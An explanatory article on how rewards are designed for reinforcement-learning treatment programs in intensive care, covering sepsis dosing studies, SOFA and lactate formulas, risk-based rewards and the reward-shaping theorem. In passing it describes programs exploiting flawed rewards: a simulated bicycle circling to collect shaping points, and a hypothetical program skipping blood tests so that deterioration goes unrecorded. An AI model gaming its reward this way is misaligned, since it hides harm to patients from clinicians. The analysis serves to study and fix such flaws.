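# Reward design for clinical reinforcement learning: survival, organ-failure scores and physiological targets

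## How a treatment rule is learned from intensive-care records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for choosing actions step by step. Numbers called rewards grade the results, and the program looks for the rule that makes their total as large as possible. Researchers have applied the method to intensive care because clinicians there adjust drugs, fluids and ventilators many times a day and hospitals keep detailed records of what follows. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 16 of them on drug dosing. Before learning starts, the designer has to decide which result counts as good for the patient and put a number on it, because intensive care has no rules that define winning as a board game does.

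### A patient with sepsis

*Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* (2026) quotes the current definition of sepsis as "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection". Blood vessels widen, the heart pumps less strongly and fluid leaks out of the circulation, so blood pressure falls and the organs receive too little oxygen. In an invented example, a 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kg has pneumonia, and her mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, has dropped to 56 mmHg.

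Besides giving antibiotics, her doctors can support her circulation in two main ways. Intravenous fluids refill the vessels, though *Restrictive Versus Liberal Fluid Strategy for Initial Resuscitation in Sepsis* (2026) lists fluid in the lungs and diluted clotting factors among the harms of giving too much. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure. Norepinephrine, the usual first choice, tightens the vessels and pushes blood from the veins back towards the heart, as *Hour-1 Sepsis Bundle* (2026) explains.

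The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg, and suggest 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or older. They also suggest at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram within three hours, or 2.1 litres for this patient. After that, as *Precision fluid therapy in sepsis* (2026) notes, the guidelines give no volume target and favour neither a generous nor a sparing strategy. Doctors therefore treat similar patients differently, and a learning program can use those differences.

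### From a hospital stay to a trajectory

A common set-up comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), which used data on 17,898 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, a public set of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The paper dates the onset of sepsis to when a doctor prescribes antibiotics or takes a sample for culture, whichever comes first, provided that the other follows within a set time and the patient shows organ dysfunction. Each patient's record runs from up to 24 hours before onset to 48 hours after it and is divided into four-hour windows, which gives at most 18 steps.

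For each time window, the researchers compute a state, which is a list of 48 numbers that includes age, blood pressure, laboratory results and urine output. If a window contains several readings of the same variable, they take the mean or the sum. The method makes the strong assumption that these 48 numbers contain everything from the past that matters for what happens next (the Markov property).

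An action is the treatment given during the window. Raghu and colleagues sort the total volume of fluid into five bins, one for none and four for the quartiles of the non-zero doses. They do the same with the highest vasopressor dose, which gives 25 possible combinations. The invented patient receives her 2.1 litres of fluid and no vasopressor in window seven, the first after onset, so the action might be fluid bin 4 and vasopressor bin 0. In window eight her doctors reduce the fluid and start norepinephrine.

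Her trajectory is the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a treatment protocol, but one that can use far more detail about the individual patient. The return is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards counted for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, which is at most 1. If γ is 0.99 and her only reward is 100 in window 18, her return from window 1 is 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or about 84.

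The trajectory stops 48 hours after onset, even if the patient stays in hospital for another three weeks. The designer attaches the reward for survival to the last window, so it can reflect events long after the last recorded dose.

### Learning values backwards from the outcome

Many of these programs compare doses by estimating an action value, Q(s,a), which is the expected return if a patient in state s receives action a now and the best action at every later step. Suppose the final reward is +100 for survival or −100 for death, and the reward at every other step is 0. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives this scale as an example from sepsis research. Without discounting, a Q of 40 then corresponds to a 70% chance of survival, because 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40.

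The Bellman equation links each value to the one after it: the value of an action now equals the reward now plus γ times the best value available in the next state. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, turns this equation into a correction that it applies to one recorded step at a time:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over all actions a′ possible in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each correction moves the old estimate. Suppose the current estimate for the patient's treatment in window eight is 40, the step brings no reward, and the highest of the 25 values in window nine is 60. With γ at 0.99, the target is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, which is 19.4 above the old estimate. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 40 + 1.94 = 41.94. If the designer had also given 2 points for a better blood test result at this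 step, the target would have been 61.4 and the new estimate 42.14.

The 60 in window nine ultimately comes from the end of the stay. All values might start at zero. In a survivor's last window there is no next state, so the target is 100 and the estimate moves from 0 to 10. If the program then updates the previous window, the target is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 and the estimate moves from 0 to 0.99. Many passes over thousands of trajectories carry the outcomes back to the earliest doses, while deaths lower the values of similar states and treatments. This is how the algorithm handles credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier treatments caused a later outcome.

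A table of values works when there are few distinct states. With 48 continuous measurements, hardly any two patients are in the same state, so Raghu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Q. Their network splits Q into the value of the patient's condition and the advantage of the chosen dose, because a patient close to discharge may do well on almost any dose. The final policy picks the action with the highest Q in each state.

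### Why the learning is offline

Clinical studies mostly use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program has only past records and must judge a new policy from what clinicians did. They do so because letting a program try doses on septic patients, as it would try moves in a video game, would be "infeasible or even unethical", in the words of Riachi and colleagues.

The records limit what the program can learn. The maximum in the update runs over all 25 actions, including doses that no clinician gave to a comparable patient. The network estimates values for those doses too, and if an estimate is too high, there is no record to correct it. Riachi and colleagues describe a related failure in work by Raghu's group, in which a learned policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Raghu's group attributed this to the small number of severe cases in the records.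 Gottesman and colleagues (2018) instead suggested that aggressive treatment of the recorded severe cases had still led to poor rewards, because the reward penalised high organ-failure scores, and that the records lacked untreated patients who might have shown that withholding treatment was worse. Raghu and colleagues also acknowledge that factors missing from their 48 measurements could confound the results. For example, a doctor may raise a dose because of something seen at the bedside that was not recorded.

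The same problem arises when researchers evaluate the new policy. Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate the return patients would have had under it. Importance sampling, a basic method, reweights the recorded trajectories. At each step it divides the probability of the recorded dose under the new policy by its probability under the clinicians' practice, then multiplies these ratios along the stay. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 18 steps gives a patient a weight of nearly 1,500. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, one recorded dose that differs from its recommendation reduces the patient's weight to zero. A few patients can therefore determine the estimate, and the effective sample size falls far below the number of records. Riachi and colleagues describe several fixes, most of which accept some bias in exchange for more stable estimates, and Raghu and colleagues warn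 that their own estimates may be unreliable. Every version estimates a return in the units of the chosen reward, so evaluating a policy in organ-failure points does not estimate how many patients would die under it.

### The measurements available during the stay

MAP is the measurement that vasopressors most directly change. Lactate is a blood chemical that often rises when tissues lack oxygen or when the liver clears it slowly. The P/F ratio describes how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. It is the oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. The invented patient has an oxygen pressure of 96 mmHg while breathing 40% oxygen, so her ratio is 96 / 0.4 = 240 mmHg. NEWS2, the second version of the National Early Warning Score, needs no laboratory tests. According to *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel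 SOFA-2 Score* (2026), it combines breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, heart rate, consciousness and temperature into a total from 0 to 20, where higher is worse.

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) is the most important score for reward design. It rates each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, for a total of 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning worse organ failure. Intensive-care specialists created it in 1994 to describe how organ failure develops over time. *The SOFA score*, a history of the measure, stresses that they did not design it to predict outcome, although they expected it to correlate with mortality.

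In *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the first revision of the SOFA score in almost thirty years. The table compares the main revised thresholds with the originals, as reprinted in *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score* by Moreno, Rhodes and colleagues (2023).

| Organ system and measurement | Original SOFA: 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 points | SOFA-2: 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 points |
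|---|---|---|
| Lungs: P/F ratio, mmHg (3 and 4 points require breathing support) | ≤400 / ≤300 / ≤200 / ≤100 | ≤300 / ≤225 / ≤150 / ≤75 |
| Circulation: MAP in mmHg, then norepinephrine in µg/kg/min | MAP <70 / other drugs only / ≤0.1 / >0.1 | MAP <70 / ≤0.2 / >0.2 to 0.4 / >0.4 |
| Brain: Glasgow Coma Scale (15 is fully alert) | 13–14 / 10–12 / 6–9 / <6 | 13–14 / 9–12 / 6–8 / 3–5 |
| Kidneys: creatinine, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 / 2.0–3.4 / 3.5–4.9 / >5.0 | >1.2 / >2.0 / >3.5 / dialysis given or needed |
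| Liver: bilirubin, mg/dL | 1.2–1.9 / 2.0–5.9 / 6.0–11.9 / >12 | >1.2 / >3 / >6 / >12 |
| Clotting: platelets, thousands per µL | ≤150 / ≤100 / ≤50 / ≤20 | ≤150 / ≤100 / ≤80 / ≤50 |

Both versions also count low urine output in the kidney score. SOFA-2 adds points for drug treatment of delirium and for machines that take over the work of the heart or lungs, and it accepts a fingertip oxygen reading when there is no arterial sample. It treats missing values as normal on the first day and carries the last observation forward after that, so the score for an untested organ stays the same.

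Ranzani and colleagues developed and tested the revision, SOFA-2, on 3.34 million admissions in nine countries. It predicts death in intensive care only slightly better than the original. The probability that a patient who died had scored higher than a patient who survived is 0.79 with SOFA-2 and 0.77 with the original. Individual scores change more. In one American database, 49% of patients kept the same total, 40% scored lower and 11% scored higher. Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, found that the average rose slightly in 134,528 Japanese admissions, so the direction of the shift depends on the hospitals. They also found that, among patients with identical SOFA-2 totals, 9.0% of those whose original score was at least two points higher than their SOFA-2 score died in intensive care, against 5.0% of those whose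 original score was at least two points lower. Each version evidently reflects some risk that the other misses. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, advise researchers to calculate both for a time. A reward tuned on the original scale will not transfer unchanged to the new one.

### The outcome or its stand-ins

In window seven, the invented patient has a P/F ratio of 240, a MAP of 56 without vasopressors, a coma score of 14, creatinine of 2.3, bilirubin of 1.0 and platelets of 90. She scores 8 on the original SOFA and 7 on SOFA-2. By window nine, norepinephrine at 0.15 µg/kg/min has raised her MAP to 66, and her lactate has fallen from 4.1 to 2.9 mmol/L. Her other values are unchanged, and it is not yet known whether she will survive. A reward for higher blood pressure or lower lactate would count the treatment as a success. But her original SOFA score has risen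 to 11, because the infusion itself counts as evidence of circulatory failure, so a reward for lowering that score would penalize the same treatment. Her SOFA-2 score has risen only to 8.

The designer can wait until the patient's outcome is known and give a single terminal reward for survival or death. This reward reflects what matters to the patient, but it is one number for up to 18 dosing decisions, and it also depends on the patient's age, the infection and the care the patient receives after the record stops. In the data of Raghu and colleagues, the only evidence this reward provides about which of 25 dose combinations suits each state is that 2,315 of 17,898 patients died and the rest survived.

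Intermediate rewards are given during the stay, after nearly every dose, for changes in lactate, SOFA or blood pressure. These measurements are proxies for the outcome, and they can improve in a patient who is going to die. Raghu and colleagues combined intermediate rewards with a reward for survival and sized the intermediate rewards so that they would not outweigh it.

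## Rewards used in published sepsis and ventilation studies

### Survival as the only reward

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a program to choose fluid and vasopressor doses using a single terminal reward, +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. The discount factor was 0.99. Using 90-day survival instead of survival to hospital discharge changes which late deaths are penalized.

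The figure of 100 is arbitrary. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every Q value by that number and doesn't change the ranking of doses, so ±1 would have worked equally well. Because this design has no other rewards to weigh against survival and death, the designer doesn't have to decide how much organ failure is as bad as a death.

Riachi and colleagues note that a reward this simple increases the amount of data the program needs and leaves no room for secondary aims, such as a shorter stay or cheaper treatment. The program earns the same reward of 100 for a patient who walks out after five days and for one who leaves after six weeks on dialysis.

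### SOFA and lactate in one formula

Raghu and colleagues wanted feedback after every four-hour window, so they added an intermediate reward that compares each window with the next:

r = C₀ · 1[SOFA′ = SOFA and SOFA′ > 0] + C₁ (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

The prime marks the later window, and the 1 followed by a bracketed condition equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The constants are C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2. Because all three are negative, a rise in either measurement lowers the reward, a fall raises it, and an unchanged SOFA score above zero lowers it by 0.025. The terminal reward is +15 if the patient survived the stay in intensive care and −15 if not.

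The tanh function stays close to its input for small numbers and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. Raghu and colleagues chose it because the largest lactate changes in their data were much larger than the average change. With C₂ set to −2, no single lactate change can move the reward by more than 2 points.

Each extra SOFA point lowers the reward by 0.125, while a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L lowers it by 2 · tanh(1), or about 1.52, which is twelve times as much. Even a lactate rise of 0.06 mmol/L, too small to show in a result with one decimal place, would roughly cancel an improvement of one SOFA point. The SOFA term has no cap, but even a rise from no organ failure to the maximum score of 24 would lower the reward by only 3, about as much as two separate lactate rises of 1 mmol/L. Lactate therefore supplies most of the intermediate reward whenever it changes appreciably. Raghu and colleagues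 report that they tried several sets of constants, and they justify the final set by the need to keep the intermediate reward small. That need is a reason to limit the total, but it does not determine the ratio between the two measurements.

The formula also differs slightly from the paper's description, which includes a penalty for high SOFA scores. The only term that does not depend on a change is the 0.025 penalty for an unchanged score, and it is the same at a SOFA of 2 as at 20.

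Because each step's reward is capped, a sharp rise in lactate followed by a gradual fall can score higher than no change at all. Suppose a patient's lactate jumps from 2 to 6 mmol/L within one window and then falls by 1 in each of the next four. The cap limits the penalty for the jump to 2.00, while the four falls add 4 × 1.52 = 6.09. The patient is back at 2 mmol/L with 4.09 points more than a patient whose lactate never moved. Riachi and colleagues point out that this reward lacks the mathematical form that would guarantee that such terms leave the best policy unchanged.

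Limiting the reward at each step also does not limit the total. A fall in lactate from 12 to 2 mmol/L in ten equal steps would earn 15.2 points, slightly more than the reward for survival. Lactate that high is extreme, and survival and death differ by 30 points, so the terminal reward still dominates for a patient whose lactate drifts by a few tenths. But it dominates least in patients with the most severe disturbance, for whom choosing a dose is also hardest.

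Lactate also has a practical weakness because it is measured only when someone orders the test. If nobody does, and the researchers carry the last value forward, the recorded change is zero and the lactate term drops out of the reward. Riachi and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that chooses tests as well as treatments. It might learn to skip blood tests that would reveal a worsening infection, since unrecorded deterioration doesn't lower its reward. The programs in these studies choose only treatments, so they cannot do this, but their data still have gaps where clinicians did not order tests.

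### How much a SOFA point should weigh

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, kept the structure and changed the weights. They studied 6,660 patients from MIMIC-IV over the first 24 hours of sepsis, in two-hour windows, and let the program set fluids, three classes of vasopressor and hydrocortisone. Their intermediate reward is

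r = C₀ · SOFA + C₁ (SOFA′ − SOFA) + C₂ tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

with C₀ = −0.1, C₁ = −1 and C₂ = −2, and a terminal reward of ±25 for survival in intensive care. (As printed, the lactate term subtracts a value from itself and would always be zero, but the accompanying text describes a change in the patient's status.) The first term now depends on the level of the score, so a patient pays for organ failure in every window in which it persists.

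| From one window to the next | Raghu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate rises by 0.1 mmol/L | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Lactate rises by 1 mmol/L | −1.52 | −1.52 |
| Lactate rises by 4 mmol/L | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| SOFA rises by 1 point | −0.125 | −1, then −0.1 in each later window |
| SOFA stays at 10 | −0.025 | −1 |
| Patient dies instead of surviving | −30 | −50 |
| SOFA points that cost as much as a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L | 12.2 | 1.5 |

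A patient who stays at a SOFA of 10 for the whole day loses about 11 points under the 2022 weights, more than a fifth of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. Under the 2017 weights, the same patient loses less than half a point.

The two sets of weights can give the same two steps of treatment total rewards of opposite sign, as the invented patient with pneumonia shows. Her original SOFA score rose from 8 in window seven to 11 in window nine, while her lactate fell from 4.1 to 2.9. Suppose that in window eight her SOFA was already 11 and her lactate was 3.5. Each lactate fall of 0.6 earns 1.07 points under both designs. With the weights of Raghu and colleagues, the first step earns −0.375 + 1.07 and the second −0.025 + 1.07, for a total of +1.75. With those of Wang and colleagues, the first step earns −0.8 − 3 + 1.07 and the second −1.1 + 1.07, for a total of −2.75.

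The reward also depends on the version of the SOFA score. On SOFA-2 she goes from 7 to 8, and the total under the 2022 weights rises from −2.75 to −0.35, although nothing about the patient has changed.

Neither set of constants comes from an estimate of how strongly each measurement predicts death or responds to treatment. Wang and colleagues, like their predecessors, report trying several values. They say they emphasize intermediate changes because their system is meant to guide the first 24 hours. That is a reason to give SOFA and lactate more weight relative to survival, but it does not determine what the weights should be.

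### When the treatment is part of the score

The hypothetical patient's SOFA score rose because her doctors treated her. Under the original SOFA rules, starting norepinephrine for low blood pressure raises the circulation score from 1 point to 3 or 4, depending on the dose, even if the drug works.

Including the drug in the score makes sense for describing the patient, because someone who needs an infusion to keep a MAP of 66 is sicker than someone who has a MAP of 66 without help. A score that ignored the drug would be the same for both. But using the change in the score as a reward creates a problem, because part of the reward then depends directly on the action. Under the 2017 weights, starting norepinephrine lowers the reward by 0.25 to 0.375 points, which a lactate fall of 0.2 mmol/L would offset. Under the 2022 weights, it lowers the reward by 2 to 3 points, plus 0.2 to 0.3 in each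 later window while the infusion runs.

Stopping the drug has the reverse effect. Suppose a doctor ends an infusion of 0.15 µg/kg/min too early, and the patient's MAP falls to 62 and her lactate rises by 1 mmol/L. Her circulation score drops from 4 points to 1. With the weights of Wang and colleagues, the fall in SOFA adds 3 points to the reward and the rise in lactate subtracts 1.52, so the net reward is about +1.5 even though the patient has got worse. With the 2017 weights of Raghu and colleagues, the net reward is about −1.15, because the lactate term outweighs the SOFA term. Their low SOFA weight thus gives some protection against rewarding a doctor for stopping the drug too early, although nothing in the paper suggests that they chose it for that reason.

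Depending on how a study aligns its data, the penalty for the vasopressor may fall on the vasopressor or on whatever the doctors did just before. If the state and the dose both come from the same window, the SOFA score for window eight already includes the norepinephrine given in window eight. The reward therefore drops in the step from window seven to window eight, and the program attributes the drop to the large volume of fluid given in window seven.

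SOFA's lung score also depends on treatment. A patient with a P/F ratio of 150 gets 2 points while breathing unaided and 3 with breathing support. SOFA-2 reduces the jump in points for norepinephrine, but adds a new jump by giving 4 kidney points for dialysis. A ventilation or dialysis study that took its reward from SOFA would have the same problem that sepsis studies have with vasopressors.

It is hard to tell from the policies how much this matters in practice. The formula used by Wang and colleagues carries the larger penalty on vasopressors, yet their policy would have given these drugs to 14.1% of patients in the first two hours and 13.7% in the next two, compared with 10.7% and 11.8% under the clinicians. It also tended towards larger doses of norepinephrine and of vasopressin-type drugs. The penalty on its own should have reduced vasopressor use, so it evidently did not decide the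 outcome. The estimated benefits of early vasopressors, in lactate or in survival, may have outweighed it, or the method, which keeps its choices close to recorded practice, may have limited the penalty's effect. Separating these explanations would require a policy trained on the same patients without the SOFA term.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) adds a guideline penalty to the reward used to train SepsisAgent, a treatment adviser built on a language model. The rest of the reward uses the formula from the first paper, published nine years earlier, with C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125, C₂ = −2 and a terminal reward of ±15. The added penalty is a fixed 10 points for violating sepsis guidelines, which include starting a vasopressor if MAP stays below 65 mmHg after adequate fluid. Withholding the drug from such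 a patient now lowers the reward by 10, while giving it lowers the reward by at most 0.375 through SOFA. The penalty therefore outweighs the flaw in the score for this decision, but it also builds the rule into the reward, so the program can no longer discover from the data that the rule is wrong for some patients.

Wu and colleagues then multiply the total by 0.1 and clip it to between −2 and 2, which limits it to 20 of the original points in either direction. The clipping makes the guideline penalty uneven. Without the intermediate rewards, a violation lowers a survivor's total from +15 to +5, the full 10 points. For a patient who dies, it lowers the total from −15 to −25, but clipping limits the total to −20, so only half of the penalty applies. If the patient's measurements had already brought the total down to −20, a violation would not lower the reward any further.

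After full training, SepsisAgent's recommendations followed the guidelines in 97.95% of cases. Training on worked examples alone had already brought the figure to 96.89%, so the reward added little. Extreme underdosing and overdosing, which were not part of the reward, fell from 0.51% to 0.22% of actions during reinforcement learning. This drop is better evidence that reinforcement learning improved safety, although it was measured by applying rules to the recommendations, not by observing patients.

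### Rewards from a predicted risk of death

One objection to choosing weights for SOFA and lactate by hand is that weights learned from data could be better. A statistical model can use all the measurements to estimate a patient's chance of dying. The designer then rewards treatment for lowering this estimate, so the model determines how much each measurement counts.

Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 15,415 patients from MIMIC-III. They trained a small neural network to predict death from the measurements in a single window. If f is the predicted probability now and f′ the one in the next window, the reward they describe is the fall in the log-odds:

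r = log( f / (1 − f) ) − log( f′ / (1 − f′) )

The formula as printed also multiplies the second logarithm by f′, which is missing from the description in words. They used log-odds because the predicted probabilities varied over a fairly narrow range. The rewards lay between −3 and 3 over more than 186,000 steps.

Log-odds stretch the probability scale near 0 and 1. A fall in risk from 50% to 45% gives a reward of 0.20, while a fall from 10% to 5% gives 0.75, nearly four times as much for the same five percentage points. A designer who cared equally about every expected death would use the probability itself. Log-odds also suit the way Peng and colleagues trained their network. They used batches with equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, although only 12% of the patients died, and this raises every predicted risk. In log-odds the increase is roughly constant, so it cancels when one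 value is subtracted from another.

In *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, Parbhoo, Gottesman and others (2018) used the level of the log-odds of death in hospital in each four-hour window as a penalty, on the advice of clinical colleagues. They summed the penalties with a discount factor of 0.9. Their program planned 20 hours ahead and set sedation and ventilation as well as fluids and vasopressors.

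Summing the log-odds of predicted risk favours fast improvement much more strongly than rewarding changes in them. For example, two patients might both start at a risk of 50%, where the log-odds are 0, and reach 20%, where they are −1.39, one in the first of five windows and the other in the last. Without discounting, the rewards used by Peng and colleagues total 1.39 for both patients, because the total depends only on the starting and final risk. Under the discounted sum used by Parbhoo and colleagues, where lower is better, the early improver scores −5.68 and the late one −0.91.

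It also makes the total cost depend on the length of the record. Each window in which a patient's risk is above 50% adds to the cost, until the patient dies. Unless death carries a separate penalty, an early death can produce a lower total than a long and dangerous illness. A fixed planning span of 20 hours limits this effect during planning, but not when researchers add up costs over whole stays of different lengths.

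In both designs, errors in the risk model carry over into the reward. Peng and colleagues' network classified 73.1% of test observations correctly. Predicting survival for every patient in their cohort would be right for 88% of them, but it would be useless as a reward because it would never change.

Even a model that was accurate for every recorded patient could be wrong for patients treated under a new policy, because its predictions reflect the care that clinicians gave the recorded patients. Suppose that 20% of recorded patients with a lactate of 4 mmol/L died, and that nearly all of them received prompt treatment. The model would learn to predict a 20% risk of death at that lactate. Under a new policy that delays treatment, 35% of such patients might die, but the model would still predict 20%, and the reward would not reflect the harm.

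Including the treatment among the model's inputs does not solve this problem. Doctors give the most norepinephrine to the sickest patients, so a high dose predicts death even when the drug prevents it, and a policy could lower the predicted risk simply by lowering the dose. SOFA has the same problem, except that a committee fixed its weight for the dose, whereas here the model learns the weight. If the designer leaves the dose out, the model cannot distinguish a patient held at a MAP of 66 by a large infusion from one who maintains it unaided, and a policy could lower the predicted risk by raising the pressure with more drug. The attributes in Peng and colleagues' data include the vasopressor dose, the volume of fluid and the SOFA score itself.

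The neural network policy of Peng and colleagues treated patients more aggressively than the clinicians did. It combined medium to high fluid volumes with medium to high vasopressor doses 70% more often, and chose the maximum of both 3.8 times as often. Peng and colleagues suspect that errors in the network's value estimates were the cause, and restricted it to doses that clinicians had given to at least 1% of similar patients. The reward could also have contributed, but they did not train the network with a different reward, so they could not tell whether it did.

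They chose to optimise accumulated low risk instead of mortality because they could not reliably evaluate policies against mortality. They calculated the risk from current measurements alone, without the patient's history, so that clinicians could interpret the reward more easily. In off-policy evaluation, their best policy scored between 5.03 and 5.72, depending on the method, compared with 3.76 for the clinicians. These scores are based on predicted risk, not deaths.

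A reward based on survival can still depend on a prediction. SepsisAgent trains on simulated patients, and there is no record of how they would have fared under doses that no doctor gave. Wu and colleagues therefore use a model of patient responses that also predicts the outcome. The probability that it assigns a higher risk of death to a patient who died than to one who survived is 0.80. Their reward of ±15 matches the one used in 2017, but it depends on this prediction rather than on a patient's recorded outcome.

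### Target ranges and the size of the total

Some designers give a reward when a measurement is in a healthy range, rather than when it improves. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for tube feeding, where a program sets calories, protein and water every four hours. The study, which used data from 11,378 MIMIC-IV patients, is not about sepsis or ventilation, but it contains the most explicit attempt to keep intermediate rewards from outweighing the reward for survival.

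Tan and colleagues base the reward on three blood values that respond to feeding. The target ranges are 100 to 180 mg/dL for glucose, 2.5 to 4.5 mg/dL for phosphate and 135 to 145 mmol/L for sodium. For each value they compute u, its distance from the middle of the range divided by half the width of the range. The reward is 1 − |u| inside the range and 1 − (u² + 1)/2 outside it. A glucose of 140 mg/dL, the middle of the range, gives a reward of 1, while 180 gives 0, 220 gives −1.5 and 300 gives −7.5. Small deviations reduce the reward slightly and large ones reduce it disproportionately more, which Tan and colleagues regard as close to how clinicians think.

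They also match the reward to the speed of the body's response. The reward uses glucose over the four hours after a decision, phosphate from 8 to 16 hours after it and sodium from 12 to 24 hours after it. A reward based on the next window alone would score a change in water intake before sodium had time to react. However, several later feeding decisions fall within the same 24 hours and contribute to the value that the program attributes to the first one.

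The scaling comes next. Tan and colleagues divide each of the three rewards by its typical size, so that the most variable measurement does not dominate, and add them with equal weights. For every patient they then sum these rewards over the stay and take the median of the absolute totals. Finally they multiply all intermediate rewards by

s = λ · 15 / median total

where 15 is the size of the terminal reward, which they took over from earlier sepsis work. With λ = 0.2, the typical patient's intermediate rewards add up to 3 points in size. If the median total were 60 before scaling, for example, s would be 0.05. They selected 0.2 after comparing values from 0 to 0.5 by estimated mortality.

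This improves on the 2017 cap because it limits the total over a stay, not just each step. It also replaces several unexplained constants with one number that a clinician can discuss, the size of the laboratory reward relative to the survival reward. But the limit holds only for the median patient. Someone with a total five times the median, perhaps because of a long stay with stable glucose, would collect 15 points from blood values, as much as from surviving. Equal weights are also still a choice, which Tan and colleagues made because they saw no strong clinical evidence for ranking one value above another.

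For mechanical ventilation, *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also uses target ranges, but its reward changes abruptly at their limits. Its system, EZ-Vent, chooses among 18 combinations of oxygen concentration, breath volume and the pressure maintained at the end of a breath. At each step, the reward function adds b points if mean arterial pressure is between 70 and 80 mmHg and subtracts b/2 if it is not. It also adds c points if oxygen saturation is between 94% and 98% and subtracts c/2 if it is not. Survival to hospital discharge adds a points and death subtracts a/2. The researchers tuned all three constants during training.

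Halving the penalties makes the reward lenient, since one gain of b offsets two losses of b/2 and a patient whose MAP is in range only a third of the time has a total reward of zero. Unlike in the feeding reward, the penalty does not depend on how far a value is out of range, so a MAP of 69 gets the same penalty as a MAP of 40. The MAP range is also debatable, because the invented patient, with a MAP of 66 on norepinephrine, meets the guideline target of 65 mmHg but would lose b/2 in every step. Liu and colleagues support their oxygen range with randomised trials, some of which found evidence of higher mortality at saturations below 93%.

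Blood pressure is also an odd measure of ventilator settings because vasopressors change it more directly than the ventilator does. EZ-Vent does not choose vasopressor doses. Liu and colleagues include the dose in the patient's state so that the program can take it into account, but the program can still receive a reward because a nurse raised the infusion.

EZ-Vent's time steps also affect its reward. The basic step is four hours, but a fall in oxygen saturation below 90%, a low oxygen pressure or an abnormal blood acidity splits it into shorter steps of at least one hour. Each step has its own reward, so four unstable hours can count up to four times as much as four stable ones. That may be desirable, since settings matter most in unstable hours, but b and c therefore do not have a fixed value per hour of treatment.

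Other ventilation projects use different rewards. DeepVent (2022) adds an intermediate reward based on a version of APACHE II, a score that rates how ill an intensive-care patient is. IntelliLung (2025) combines physiological ranges with ventilator-free days, the number of days a patient is alive and breathing without the machine. Unlike a reward of ±100 for survival or death, ventilator-free days distinguish between survivors, but the designer must decide how a death compares with a month on the ventilator.

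## What mathematics says about adding intermediate rewards

Some of these designers kept the intermediate rewards small so that they would not outweigh survival. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes one kind of intermediate reward and proves that it cannot change which policy is best, however large it is. The result can also be used to test the formulas in use.

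### The shaping theorem

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, uses a simulated bicycle to show how an added reward can draw a program away from its goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so riding back and forth gains 1 point per round trip, and enough round trips earn more than reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who saw similar behaviour in a more complicated simulation, where their program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

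The remedy is to take 3 points away for every move back. A round trip then adds nothing, and the bicycle has a reason to reach the goal. Ng and colleagues generalised this idea. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how good the state is, and adds to the reward for a step from s to s′ the shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, adding this term does not change which policies are best. Φ can be any function of the state, even a poor guess.

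The proof only requires adding up the terms. Suppose a trajectory has three steps and visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With later terms discounted as usual, the shaping terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For N steps, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes it out,

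return with shaping = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

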